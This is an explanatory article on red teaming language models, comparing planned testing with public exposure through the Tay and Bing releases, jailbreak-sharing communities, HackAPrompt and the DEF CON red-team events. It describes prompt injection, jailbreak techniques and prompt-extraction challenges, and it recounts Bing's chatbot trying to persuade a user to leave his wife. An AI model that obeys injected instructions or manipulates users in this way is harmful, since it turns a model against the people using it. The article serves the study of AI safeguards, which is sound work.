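# Systematic testing and public exposure as ways to find weaknesses in AI models

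## What adversarial testing is, and what the two sides claim

Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses, before or after release. Developers of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use it to learn how someone could get harmful help from a model or turn it against its user. Nobody can list every way of attacking such a model, so every tester leaves most of them untried. One side of a long-running debate wants testers to choose openly which attacks to try. It favours systematic testing, in which testers fix the targets, methods, budget and scoring in advance so that others can repeat the work. The other side favours public exposure, which means letting anyone interact with the model, through a release or an open contest, and learning from what they find.

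### Where the practice comes from

In 1812 the Prussian army adopted Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game with blue pieces for its own troops and red ones for the enemy. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) trace the use of these colours from Kriegsspiel to the RAND Corporation's Cold War simulations for the US government, where the red team played the Soviet Union. According to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), the US military was using the term formally by the 1960s. In the 1980s the National Security Agency had independent evaluators attack classified computer systems and report what needed repair, and the wider computer security industry adopted the practice. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) described red teaming, with limits to prevent lasting damage, as a common tool in the military and computer security, and suggested trying it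 on AI.

AI testers adopted the practice of having someone play the enemy but dropped much of the procedure around it. A computer security red team agrees "rules of engagement" with the system's owner, which set out what it may attack, which adversary it is imitating, and what it must report and when. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about computer security ones. The AI papers reported no such preparatory stage, and no scanning or vulnerability analysis. None of the security papers reported an attack on an AI component. Majumdar and colleagues see another loss, because military red teams existed to question a plan before anyone had committed to it, whereas AI companies mostly attack systems they have already built.

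### Why a language model is unlike ordinary software

A conventional program usually accepts input in a defined form, returns the same result for the same input, and comes with some statement of the correct result. A language model differs in all three respects.

An AI model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of any document it opens as text, and models often have trouble telling instructions from other material. This makes indirect prompt injection possible, in which instructions hidden in material an AI agent reads make it act against its user's wishes. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, an account of Microsoft's experience, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) give the example of an assistant that summarises email. A scammer sends a message containing a hidden instruction, and the assistant shows the user a malicious link,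 even though the user has typed nothing unusual.

One refusal is weak evidence that a model will refuse again, because models normally pick each next word partly by chance. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small and by now old model, without trying to trick it. In their baseline run, an AI judge that checked whether answers were specific and convincing rated none of them harmful. When they repeated each request 100 times in the same words, half of the requests produced at least one answer that the same judge rated harmful. Some of those ratings may be errors, since picking the worst of 100 answers also picks out the judge's mistakes.

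The most awkward difference may be that there is no statement of correct behaviour. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined a published set of 160 requests that were supposed to break AI companies' usage policies. Of the ten under "political activities", they judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in one case, seven were borderline, and two were clearly fine. A model that answered all ten would still have looked very unsafe on this test.

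AI models are also harder to repair than ordinary software. A small change to the code often removes a software flaw, while many well-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. Sinha and colleagues point out that ordinary computing also has a few flaws without a known fix, such as Spectre in modern processors, so the difference is one of degree. A software tester who finds a flaw can usually reproduce and explain it, but someone who finds a prompt that elicits a harmful answer may not know how often it will work, why it worked, or which other prompts would do the same.

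### Safeguards, jailbreaks and success rates

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. One is training the model to refuse. Another is a safety classifier, a separate AI system that checks requests or outputs and blocks those it flags as dangerous. A third is monitoring for patterns of misuse afterwards.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests and a narrow one works on few, but organisations define "universal" differently. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), in its 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, uses the term for a jailbreak that overrides safeguards across a range of categories of harmful request. Anthropic, which develops Claude, applied it in June 2026 to a method that would unlock a wide range of capabilities within a single category,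 cyberattacks. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text works on many different requests, possibly in unrelated fields. Two announcements that no universal jailbreak was found can therefore mean different things.

The attack success rate has the same problem, but worse. It is meant to be successful attacks divided by attempts, but many studies count *goals* instead, so a harmful request counts as a success if any one of a hundred tries works. For independent tries that each succeed with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that when p is 1%, 90 tries raise this chance to about 60%. At 392 tries it reaches 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues chose 392 because they had found a study that gave its own method 392 responses per request and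 a rival method only one, then reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for the rival.

The definition of success matters at least as much. Nguyen and colleagues tested three models with attacks that translate a request into a less widely spoken language. The attacks' success rate was 96.0% when any answer without a stock refusal phrase counted, but 2.7% when the AI judge had to find the answer specific and convincing. The researchers looked at 50 of one model's final answers, and 31 merely translated the request back into English.

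### The size of the attack space

The attack space is the set of all inputs, and sequences of inputs, that an attacker could try. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If a model has 100,000 possible tokens, each position in a 20-token input, roughly one sentence, can hold any of 10^5 tokens, so there are (10^5)^20 = 10^100 possible inputs of that length. A billion computers each trying a billion of these a second since the Big Bang would have tried about 4 × 10^35 by now. Real conversations are far longer than a sentence and may include images and files.

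Most of those sequences are gibberish, and vast numbers of the rest paraphrase one another, so 10^100 is not an estimate of how many weaknesses a model has. But there are too many sequences to test them all. Coverage is how much of the attack space, or of the possible harms, a test has examined. Counting prompts is useless for measuring it, because ten thousand stored prompts and a year of conversations with a billion users both make up practically zero per cent of the possible sequences.

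Testers therefore count kinds of attack, grouping them by technique, such as role-play or disguised wording, and by the harm that would follow, such as fraud or the theft of private data. Thirty techniques and twenty harms make 600 combinations, which a team can work through. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting from the harm and working back to how an attacker might cause it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts attacks by the stage of a system's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

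Grouping works to the extent that attacks of one kind behave alike, and with language models a small change of wording can break that assumption. Such a grid also leaves out techniques nobody has thought of yet, and its list of harms can be incomplete in the same way. Microsoft's team worked out new categories of harm as models became more persuasive, because existing test sets covered only harms that people had already described.

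Neither side promises to eliminate every weakness in a model, but they disagree about how to use limited effort. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical work according to which, for any output a model has some chance of producing, there is a long enough prompt that will elicit it. They conclude that the realistic aim is to make attacks not worth attempting. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) likewise calls full resistance to jailbreaks probably impossible for any model.

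### The two positions

The case for systematic testing starts from testers' limited time. Because attackers take the easiest route, Sinha and colleagues want testers to decide which attackers matter, imitate them closely, and focus on the weaknesses they would really use. A plan also makes a failed search informative, if the team records what it tried, for how long, and what would have counted as success. A month without complaints from the public is harder to interpret, since it could mean that the model is sound or that nobody competent looked. Repeatable tests let a developer check that a repair worked and let outsiders compare two models. Agreed reporting gets a finding to everyone who needs it. Sinha and colleagues describe a method of extracting training data that researchers disclosed to OpenAI. OpenAI patched it, but Google later released models with the same weakness, which better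 coordination might have prevented.

The case for public exposure starts with the fact that a plan covers only what its makers imagined. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, observed that a company's predictions about harm determine whom it puts on the red team and which scenarios they test, so its blind spots carry over into the results. Sinha and colleagues, who favour planning, grant that AI models routinely fail in ways people did not predict, and that it is often unclear how to look for rare failures. A crowd can find such failures by chance, without a theory of where they are. It needs no programming skill and no access to the model's internals, which is why CSET in 2023 called experimenting with prompts "an accessible, attention-grabbing way" to explore these systems. Amateurs' methods are not necessarily inferior, since Microsoft's team found that basic techniques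 often worked as well as mathematically optimised ones, and sometimes better. A crowd also knows things that staff do not. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024), in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, recall that social media companies which first relied on their own employees to judge content often underestimated the harms that women and minorities faced.

"Accessible", though, only describes who can join in and at what cost. A crowd may still cover little ground, because ten thousand people may all try versions of the same popular trick. After an ordinary release, someone who finds a serious weakness may also exploit it rather than report it. CSET's 2023 article itself treats red teaming as one phase of a broader testing process. The strongest argument for exposure is therefore the narrower one that it can reveal surprises, which holds even when a test plan is well run.

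### How planned, and how open

Much of the dispute confuses how much testers plan with who may take part. NIST's glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, for example, combines the two when it defines the practice as a "structured testing effort", often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers. Structure concerns planning, while a controlled environment and developers' cooperation have more to do with access. A test can be structured without restricting access, or the reverse.

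| | Only chosen testers | Anyone |
|---|---|---|
| **Targets and scoring fixed in advance** | In-house test suite | Scored public contest |
| **Testers choose what to look for** | Closed expert exercise | Ordinary product release |

With an in-house suite, a developer runs the same stored attacks against each new version of a model. In a closed expert exercise, the testing is usually open-ended, meaning that invited specialists mostly choose what to look for and how, though some of these exercises are planned much more tightly. A scored contest is open to the public and only partly planned, because the organizers set the targets and the rules for winning but usually let entrants choose their methods. The 2023 contest at the DEF CON hacker conference was an early and loose example. A product release is open to everyone and involves no planned testing. Other arrangements fall in between, including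 bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses that meet stated rules, and the limited trial release that CSET recommended in 2025 as a supplement to red teaming.

People who contrast systematic testing with public exposure tend to have the top left and bottom right corners in mind, which differ in both respects. If a release reveals a weakness that the test suite missed, the cause could be the users' freedom or their number. The remedy would be looser instructions for the experts in the first case and more testers in the second. A fair comparison would vary only one of these factors, for instance by giving the same experts a plan one week and letting them test freely the next.

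### Red teaming, benchmarks and capability tests

Red teamers test whether and how a system can be made to fail. One working jailbreak proves that it can, but failed attacks, however many, do not prove that no jailbreak exists. Benchmarking measures how a model scores on a fixed set of tasks or requests. This makes models easy to compare, but the method is poorly suited to discovering a new kind of harm. The two methods can inform each other, since a weakness that a red team finds can later become a benchmark item.

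Capability measurement establishes what a model can do. AISI uses automatically graded questions, long practical tasks and studies of how much a model helps real users, and brings in expert red teamers to attack the safeguards. CSET complained in 2025 that people often use the terms "red teaming" and "capability elicitation" interchangeably. The confusion matters because jailbreaking a model that knows little about weapons reveals little about them. Anthropic built this distinction into a scale for grading cyber jailbreaks that it proposed in mid-2026. A jailbreak that takes an attacker no further than existing tools gets the lowest grade, however easily it works. CSET suggested attacking a model both with and without its safeguards, so that testers can tell a request the safeguards stopped from one the model could never have fulfilled.

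## 2016 to 2023: learning from releases and crowds

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot for young Americans that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Within a day users had it posting racist and abusive messages, sometimes by making it repeat what they typed, and Microsoft took it offline. Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, wrote that week that the company had stress-tested Tay and prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this one. Microsoft had some reason for confidence, because its similar chatbot XiaoIce already had about 40 million users in China, but their behavior had given little warning of how Twitter users would treat Tay.

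Tay's release was an accidental test. Within hours it exposed a weakness that Microsoft's own testers had missed, but Tay publicly insulted people in the process. Over the next seven years, developers and researchers looked for ways to find weaknesses as quickly with less harm.

### A paid crowd

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), by Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, describes how Anthropic hired 324 crowdworkers in the United States, most of them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, to attack chatbots that the public could not yet use. Workers held a conversation with the assistant and tried to make it behave badly. They were given a short list of sample topics but no definition of "harmful". At each turn the model produced two answers and the worker picked the worse one, which gave them twice as many chances to catch a failure. Afterwards they rated their own success from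 0 to 4. Those on Mechanical Turk earned $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations.

The team collected 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes, the largest with 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). Each size came in four versions. The first was a plain model, and the second was also given sample conversations of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The third drafted 16 answers and offered the two least harmful. Anthropic had trained the fourth by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kind of answer people prefer. Only the fourth became harder to attack as size increased, as measured by an automatic harm score. The attackers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size. The third version was the hardest to attack overall, although the researchers suspected that it mostly avoided answering.

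One comparison favours live attackers over fixed prompts as a way to test models. In Anthropic's earlier work with fixed prompts, the sample conversations had seemed to make a model much less toxic, but they made no discernible difference against people who could change their approach in mid-conversation. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the fixed prompts may have been less adversarial.

However, about 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Some reused the same template to collect insults, which made sense because they were paid per task. The researchers saw no attempts to obtain malicious code, even though the models had been trained partly on code. Anthropic staff testing informally found role-play attacks that do not appear in the published data. Reviewers also disagreed about which attacks had worked. When three of them rated a sample of 1,000 conversations, their agreement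 with one another and with the attacker was 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure. Ganguli and colleagues thought it might be worth combining free exploration with a list of harms to test.

### ChatGPT and Bing

OpenAI had been moving towards learning from releases for some years. In 2019 it held back GPT-2, an early text generator, for fear of misuse. It later wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that this approach was more cautious than the system's apparent power warranted. From June 2020 it gave developers and researchers access to its newer models. After about two years of this, it wrote in *Language model safety and misuse* that it had learned that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most.

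OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and people began attacking it immediately. *Generative Red Team Recap*, a retrospective by an organiser of AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists, describes new forums for breaking the safeguards and thousands of tweets about harmful answers. The people posting these did not follow coordinated disclosure, the computer security custom of telling a company about a flaw and giving it time to fix it before making the flaw public.

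In *Our approach to AI safety*, OpenAI said it had spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it. But "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", it wrote, because nobody can predict every way people will use or abuse a model. OpenAI therefore considered learning from real use a critical part of safety. In a later statement, it made explicit its assumption that AI progress is continuous and each system is a reasonable guide to the next. The argument depends on this assumption, because if a new model were suddenly far more dangerous than the last, its first public failure might do irreversible damage.

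Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot to a wider audience on 7 February 2023. The programmer Simon Willison collected its strangest answers on a page that drew over a million visitors, he reported in *Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing* (2023). In *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, Kevin Roose of the New York Times described talking to it for more than two hours. He turned to existential questions, and the chatbot declared its love for him and tried to convince him to leave his wife. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that such things would be "impossible to discover in the lab" (also quoted in Fortune, 2023). According to LAist, another executive, Yusuf Mehdi, told reporters that Microsoft did not regret the release, because testing with customers was the only way to find these scenarios. Within days the company limited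 each chat to five turns.

"Impossible" is too strong, because any Microsoft employee could have talked to the chatbot about its feelings for two hours. Microsoft seems to have lacked a tester inclined to do so, and one might have been enough. The Day's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you* pointed to another reason for releasing early: companies have a financial incentive to deploy a model before reducing its harms, since users discover new things to do with it.

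### Jailbreaks in circulation

Companies said they were learning from users, who were also learning from one another. For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and in open datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. They counted 1,405 jailbreaks among these prompts, relying mostly on users' own labels. The jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, of which 632 shared only one, so most were casual contributors. The users of 28 accounts kept refining their prompts for more than 100 days.

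The researchers grouped the jailbreaks by wording into 131 families. About nine in ten families had fewer than nine members, and these lasted 42 days on average. The eleven largest typically spread across seven sources and lasted 208 days, probably because people copied what worked.

Shen and colleagues then took five prompts from each of the eleven large families and tested them with 390 forbidden questions on six models, asking each question five times. On GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, the average attack success rate was 68.5%. Five of the prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for over 240 days. The average overstates the prompts' effect, because the models often answered questions on topics such as legal advice and political lobbying without any jailbreak. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November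 2023, 71% of the prompts worked less than 10% of the time. But changing 10% of the words in the most effective prompts raised their success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%, which suggests that OpenAI had blocked particular wordings more than the methods behind them.

### HackAPrompt

Unlike prompt-sharing sites, which hold only what people chose to post, a contest can also log failed attempts. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes an online competition that drew more than 2,800 people from over 50 countries and offered $37,500 in prizes. Each of its ten challenges gave a model an ordinary task, such as translation, and entrants had to make it print a set phrase or reveal a hidden key instead. A computer could check the result, and entrants could win without producing anything harmful. They chose among three models, and success against ChatGPT counted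 double. Harder challenges and shorter prompts also earned more points.

The organisers had followed the best practice of the time and believed their challenges were robust. Entrants solved nine of the ten within a few days. Nobody solved the tenth, which allowed only emojis and may have no solution. Entrants also came up with a technique, new to the organisers, that exploited the limit on how much text a model can handle at once.

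In the practice area, 7.7% of the 560,161 prompts worked, compared with 83.2% of the 41,596 prompts that people submitted for scoring. The tasks and models were the same, so a report could accurately give either figure as the contest's success rate. The rules also influenced which models people chose. GPT-3 was the default model in the practice area, and the organisers expected it to be the favourite, but it received only a tenth of the practice prompts. ChatGPT, which earned double points, received half. The contest measured danger only indirectly, because a model that prints a silly phrase on demand might still refuse to help with a crime. Schulhoff and colleagues thought the methods could carry over to harmful content but did not test this.

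### The Generative Red Team at DEF CON 31

The largest public exercise of the period, by number of models if not prompts, took place in August 2023 at DEF CON in Las Vegas. AI Village organised it with two nonprofits, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence. According to AI Village's retrospective, a few companies had shown interest before ChatGPT came out, but none did afterwards because their lawyers thought the organisers looked like the people who were embarrassing AI companies online. The organisers cancelled the event in January 2023, but a trial with students in March and support from the White House revived it. The companies agreed to take part on condition that the organisers conceal which model was which and wait six months to disclose the findings.

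The organisers' announcement, Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, lists models from Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI, with Microsoft also taking part. Participants had 50 minutes at one of 156 secured laptops to complete as many of 21 challenges as they could. The challenges included extracting a hidden credit card number, getting false information about a law, and making a model excuse human rights violations. The analysts later grouped the challenges under factuality, bias, misdirection and cybersecurity.

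When participants thought they had succeeded, they submitted the conversation, and independent judges decided whether to award points. At a rehearsal at Howard University in July, the organisers had learned that one person could do the first sorting but that final grades needed several people. One organiser had lacked the cultural background to grade some entries. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* describes a participant who got a model to produce the claim that doctors are more valuable than people in other professions, after which the judges disagreed about whether the model had failed.

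According to the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations over two and a half days and submitted 6,384 of them. The judges accepted 2,702, which is 15.5% of all conversations and 42% of submissions. The slides give the share of submissions accepted as 45.39%, which does not match their own totals. Success varied greatly by challenge. The table combines the slides' conversation counts with acceptance rates from ITPro Today's *Hackers competed to uncover AI chatbots' weaknesses. Here's what they found*.

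| Challenge | Conversations | Submissions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Get a sum wrong | 1,668 | 76% |
| Describe a place that does not exist | 1,069 | 61% |
| Misstate or invent a US law | 435 | 45% |
| Treat a minority and a majority inconsistently | 191 | 40% |
| Call one group of people less valuable | 773 | 24% |
| Excuse human rights violations | 529 | 20% |

The organisers published their transparency report in April 2024. Its main finding was that participants succeeded more often by starting from a false premise than by using well-known tricks. When asked about the effects of an event that never happened, a model would often accept the premise and invent details. Axios' *Hackers force AI chatbots to break their own rules* (2024) reported that telling a model to disregard its earlier instructions failed in all 580 attempts. The transparency report lists role-play among the most successful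 strategies, but 9.8% of the 2,413 prompts that began by assigning the model a role worked, a lower rate than for conversations as a whole.

The executive summary, reproduced in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), reports that the best attacks looked much like ordinary use, so people may unintentionally lead a model to tell them what they want to hear. More encouragingly, when users wrote aggressively, the models mostly matched their tone without pushing them further, and in a few cases calmed them down.

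The models could not be compared, because the data did not show which company's model had given which answer and the companies had entered different kinds of product. Some supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied complete systems with extra layers of protection. An attack might have worked because it was clever or because the participant happened to get a poorly protected model.

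On 29 August 2023, while the analysis was still under way, Alan Mislove of the White House science office wrote in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* that the event had shown outside red teaming to be an effective way to find new risks. The results support a more modest conclusion, because the organisers had already named most of the weaknesses in the 21 challenges. The crowd showed how easily each one appeared and which approaches brought it out.

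### The case for public exposure

A community college student at DEF CON told a reporter that anyone can take part (Michigan Public, 2023). KQED reported that a student who had never used AI before led the scoreboard at one point. CyberScoop met an 11-year-old who had obtained directions to a nonexistent volcano, and a man with 20 years' experience of hacking contests who kept getting stuck. If skill at breaking software is a poor guide to skill at misleading a chatbot, hiring security experts will not give a company everything it needs.

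Open entry brings in languages and knowledge that a company's staff lack. Andreas Haupt, a doctoral student at MIT, compared answers in English and in German, his native language, and found that the models more often stated falsehoods confidently in German. Carlos Moreno, who leads a cultural nonprofit in Tulsa, asked about an early Oklahoma politician and received praise that left out the man's part in passing racist laws, an omission few testers in California would have noticed. In a much later Singaporean contest, success at one task took more than an hour and 58 techniques in English, while in Khmer the first plain question was enough, according to *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026) by IMDA, the country's media regulator. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) adds that, apart from any bugs found, taking part helps people understand how these systems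 fail and puts their own communities' concerns on the agenda.

People who attack a released product want something from it, whether forbidden content, money or a good story to post, while a hired tester carries out an assignment. The users behind the 28 persistent accounts in Shen and colleagues' data worked on their jailbreaks for months. Developers can learn from these users' choices which attacks people care enough to make, something test planners can only guess. Contests provide less of this evidence because their entrants want points.

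Releasing a model also reveals uses that its developers did not plan. Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic, said in February 2023 that GPT-3's developers learned from a user's tweet that it could build websites in JavaScript. He said "you have to deploy it to a million people" to discover some of what a model can do. Developers who do not know that a model can do something will not test how people might abuse it.

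The remaining advantage of public exposure is volume. Suppose a failure occurs in one conversation in 100,000. A team that holds 1,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing it, while a million users who hold one each are almost certain to produce it, ten times on average. Michael Sellitto, a policy official at Anthropic, told CyberScoop that red teaming at scale was the one thing a company could not do internally. Researchers had already begun to generate attacks automatically, however. The calculation assumes that the million conversations are as varied as ordinary use, and that someone recognises the failure when it appears and tells the developer.

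### The costs, and the replies

With public exposure, someone has to encounter a failure before the developer learns of it. In one trial before DEF CON, a person told a model the ages of three children, and it answered with a detailed story about a kidnapping. The tester expected bad output, but a parent at home would have had no warning. Defenders of exposure reply that it can be gradual, as when Microsoft first gave Bing's chatbot to a limited set of users, or that it can rely on volunteers who know what to expect. The DEF CON organisers dropped image generators, which they thought more likely to upset people, and had a therapist on call, though nobody asked to see one. These precautions work, but they weaken the argument from motives, because a warned volunteer on a supervised laptop behaves less like a real user or criminal.

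OpenAI replied that society should make its mistakes while models are still weak. That was a reasonable bet in 2023, but this defence of public failure holds only while models stay weak. Cem Anil, an Anthropic researcher, said the following year that language models could not yet cause catastrophic harm, and that this might change.

Successful attacks also spread. Reddit's main jailbreaking forum gained 12,800 members in six months, and Shen and colleagues found that jailbreaks first posted there or on Discord reached prompt-sharing websites after an average of 23 days. The usual defense of public posting is that defenders can read the posts too, and that secrecy does not stop attackers from cooperating. Members of some Discord groups asked one another to keep jailbreaks off public platforms to avoid detection, and one family of jailbreaks took 142 days to reach Reddit. Public posting would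 have warned OpenAI earlier but would not necessarily have led to an earlier repair, since one highly effective prompt stayed online for eight months. The delayed disclosure agreed for DEF CON dealt better with the spread of attacks, but developers have no such agreement with users in an ordinary release.

Crowds also repeat themselves, which weakens the argument from volume. At DEF CON the three most popular challenges took up 31% of the conversations and the three least popular 5%. The challenge to find inconsistencies between languages was among the unpopular ones, although varied languages are among the best reasons for inviting a crowd. The transparency report makes the fair point that data on this scale helps to separate systemic harms from unlikely ones. If hundreds of people stumble on the same failure, it deserves attention first. But this supports using crowds to find common failures,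 while the calculation about one conversation in 100,000 was about rare ones. AI Village's retrospective recommends shorter conversations in the easier challenges, so that participants have to try different ideas instead of repeating one until the model fails.

The hardest drawback to dismiss is that many attempted attacks go unreported. After an ordinary release, the public sees the attacks that people boast about. People who try and give up rarely post about it, and those who succeed have reason to keep quiet if they want to go on using their method. The company may have logs of both, which outsiders lack, but it would have to pick the attacks out from among millions of stories and games, and the DEF CON analysts found attacks hard to distinguish from acceptable use.

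Contests can preserve failed attacks as well as successful ones. HackAPrompt's organisers recorded and published more than 500,000 failed attempts alongside the successful ones. They could do so because they had borrowed from systematic testing and fixed the targets, models and scoring beforehand. The DEF CON organisers also moved towards systematic testing. In *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32*, AI Village conceded that single examples of bad output can help testers decide where to look but do not amount to a proper evaluation.

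## 2024 to early 2025: the demand for structure and measurement

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University criticized nearly everything called red teaming. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI mentioned the practice eight times and told federal agencies to write guidelines for it, but its definition left open which risks testers should look for, who should do the testing and what should happen to the results. For *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Michael Feffer and four colleagues examined six exercises that had become public, including OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 and the 2023 event at DEF CON. They also surveyed 104 research papers and read the comments on red teaming that companies, academics and civil society groups had sent to NIST.

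### "Security theater"

The six exercises had little in common. OpenAI and Anthropic had each tested a model for six or seven months before releasing it, while crowdsourced testers typically had 30 to 50 minutes for a task, which favoured easy attacks. Some teams investigated a defined danger, such as risks to national security, and others looked for anything "harmful". Organisers published examples of the harmful behaviour in only half of the cases and never published full costs. Testers found problems in every exercise, but no developer decided against releasing its model as a result, and outsiders often could not tell whether the problems had been fixed.

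The research papers varied as much. They applied the term "red teaming" to typing prompts by hand, to software that alters a prompt until it works, and to tampering with training data. Of the 104 papers, 69 dealt only with outputs whose harmfulness people dispute, such as hate speech. Another 19 dealt only with outputs that Feffer's team thought nobody would defend, such as leaked private information.

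"Security theater" is a term for measures that make people feel safer without protecting them much. Feffer's team applied it to the habit of offering red teaming as the answer to every worry a regulator might have, not to red teaming itself. If a company can decide what to test, for how long, what to publish and what to do about the results, outsiders learn very little from hearing that it red-teamed a model.

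The researchers acknowledged that they could study only what companies had disclosed. A company that abandons a model after a bad test has little reason to publish an account of the test, so the finding that no exercise stopped a release is weaker than it sounds. They also conceded that in all six cases, red teaming had revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

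Researchers wanted to keep red teaming but give it more structure, so they drew up a list of questions for testers to answer before, during and after an exercise. Testers would specify which version of the model they were attacking, what safeguards it had, which adversary they were imitating, and whether they had that adversary's resources. They would also specify how much risk was acceptable, whether someone else could repeat the work, and who had to fix the problems they found.

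A developer has to decide whether to release a model, repair it or restrict its use. One bad answer is a poor basis for that decision unless someone also knows how often such answers occur, in what kind of use, and whether that is worse than the developer had been prepared to accept. So someone has to write down the intended behaviour and the acceptable failure rate before testing starts. Otherwise, if the developer dismisses a failure as a fluke and a critic calls it a scandal, neither can prove the other wrong.

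### From bad outputs to flaw reports

The second Generative Red Team, at DEF CON in August 2024, put this argument into practice. Participants attacked a single model, the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI's OLMo, which ran with the institute's safety classifier, WildGuard. In *To Err is AI*, McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) write that 495 people took part and submitted 200 reports in two days. Several of these researchers had sat on the panel that judged the reports.

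In 2023 participants had looked for single bad outputs. McGregor, Anoke and Judd (2024) explain in *The Missing Section of LLM Model Cards* why reporting problems this way does not work. A model that correctly refuses 99% of the prompts that would draw out toxic text will still produce billions of toxic answers. If each prompt that succeeded counted as a vulnerability, a developer might have to report billions of them separately, even if they all had the same cause. The organisers instead asked for "flaws", meaning unexpected behaviour outside the model's stated purpose and limits.

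That required the model to have a stated purpose, because nobody can show that a model departs from an unstated intention. Developers usually publish a model card, a document that describes the model, but most cards gave benchmark scores and left out the intended uses. The organisers and the institute therefore wrote a new card for OLMo, stating that the model supported all common uses of a language model and that WildGuard blocked the harmful ones. They deliberately made these claims impossibly ambitious to give the participants something to disprove.

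AI Village's *Rubric* set out three criteria for grading a report: whether it showed a violation of the model card, whether a published evaluation already covered the behaviour, and whether the evidence was sound. The third depended on how the tester had chosen and modified the prompts and how many they had tried.

Most reports failed at the first check, usually because they demonstrated only one instance of a well-known kind of failure. After the first day, the organisers raised the reward for a report that justified changing the card to $500, ten times the original sum. They also introduced a $50 reward for a single prompt that violated the card, according to AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes*. They regraded everything and paid more than 20 of these smaller rewards, mostly for jailbreaks. Then they stopped paying $50 for jailbreaks, because people could produce them in bulk.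 One security engineer who had been submitting single jailbreaks resented the change, but after several talks with the judges built systematic demonstrations and left with $2,350. The event paid out $7,400 in total according to McGregor and colleagues, or $7,850 according to DEF CON.

The best report came from Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at CSET, who describes it in CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*. Like most people, he began with a jailbreak. After talking to an organiser, he concluded that the real target was the model card, and he noticed that it did not mention legal advice. OLMo readily gave such advice and summarised laws that he had made up. He submitted eight prompts with statistics on how often each one worked. When the judges asked for 20, he wrote 12 more, and the institute added a warning about professional advice to the card.

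This was a success for the method, though a slightly artificial one, because the institute had already ruled out legal advice in other documents that participants had not seen. The gap was in the card the organisers had written for the event. While going through the reports, the judges also discovered that WildGuard was connected to OLMo more loosely than they had thought. When it flagged a request, it instructed OLMo to refuse but did not block the answer. Some of the jailbreaks may have worked only because of this setting.

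### What eight failures in 200 trials show

One aim of the event was to teach hackers to think in terms of failure rates. In feedback that AI Village published, the judges asked one participant what failure rate the card specified and what rate the participant had observed.

Suppose a model card gives a failure rate of 1% for a certain kind of request, and a tester sends the model 200 requests of that kind. If that rate is right, about two should fail. The chance of seeing no failures is 0.99^200, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one is about 87%. One bad answer is therefore roughly in line with the published rate.

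Now suppose the tester counts eight failures. If each request fails independently with a probability of 1%, the chance of exactly k failures is

C(200, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(200−k),

where C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 200 requests fail. Adding this up for k from 0 to 7 gives about 99.9%. Eight or more failures would therefore occur in only about one such test in 1,000, and the tester has good reason to doubt the card. The observed rate is 4%, but with so few failures the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 8%. The tester can reject the card's figure without being able to put a precise one in its place.

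This works only if the 200 requests are a fair sample of the kind the card describes and the tester chooses them before seeing the answers. Two hundred rewordings of a prompt that had already made the model fail would produce many failures, but they would be weak evidence of the general failure rate.

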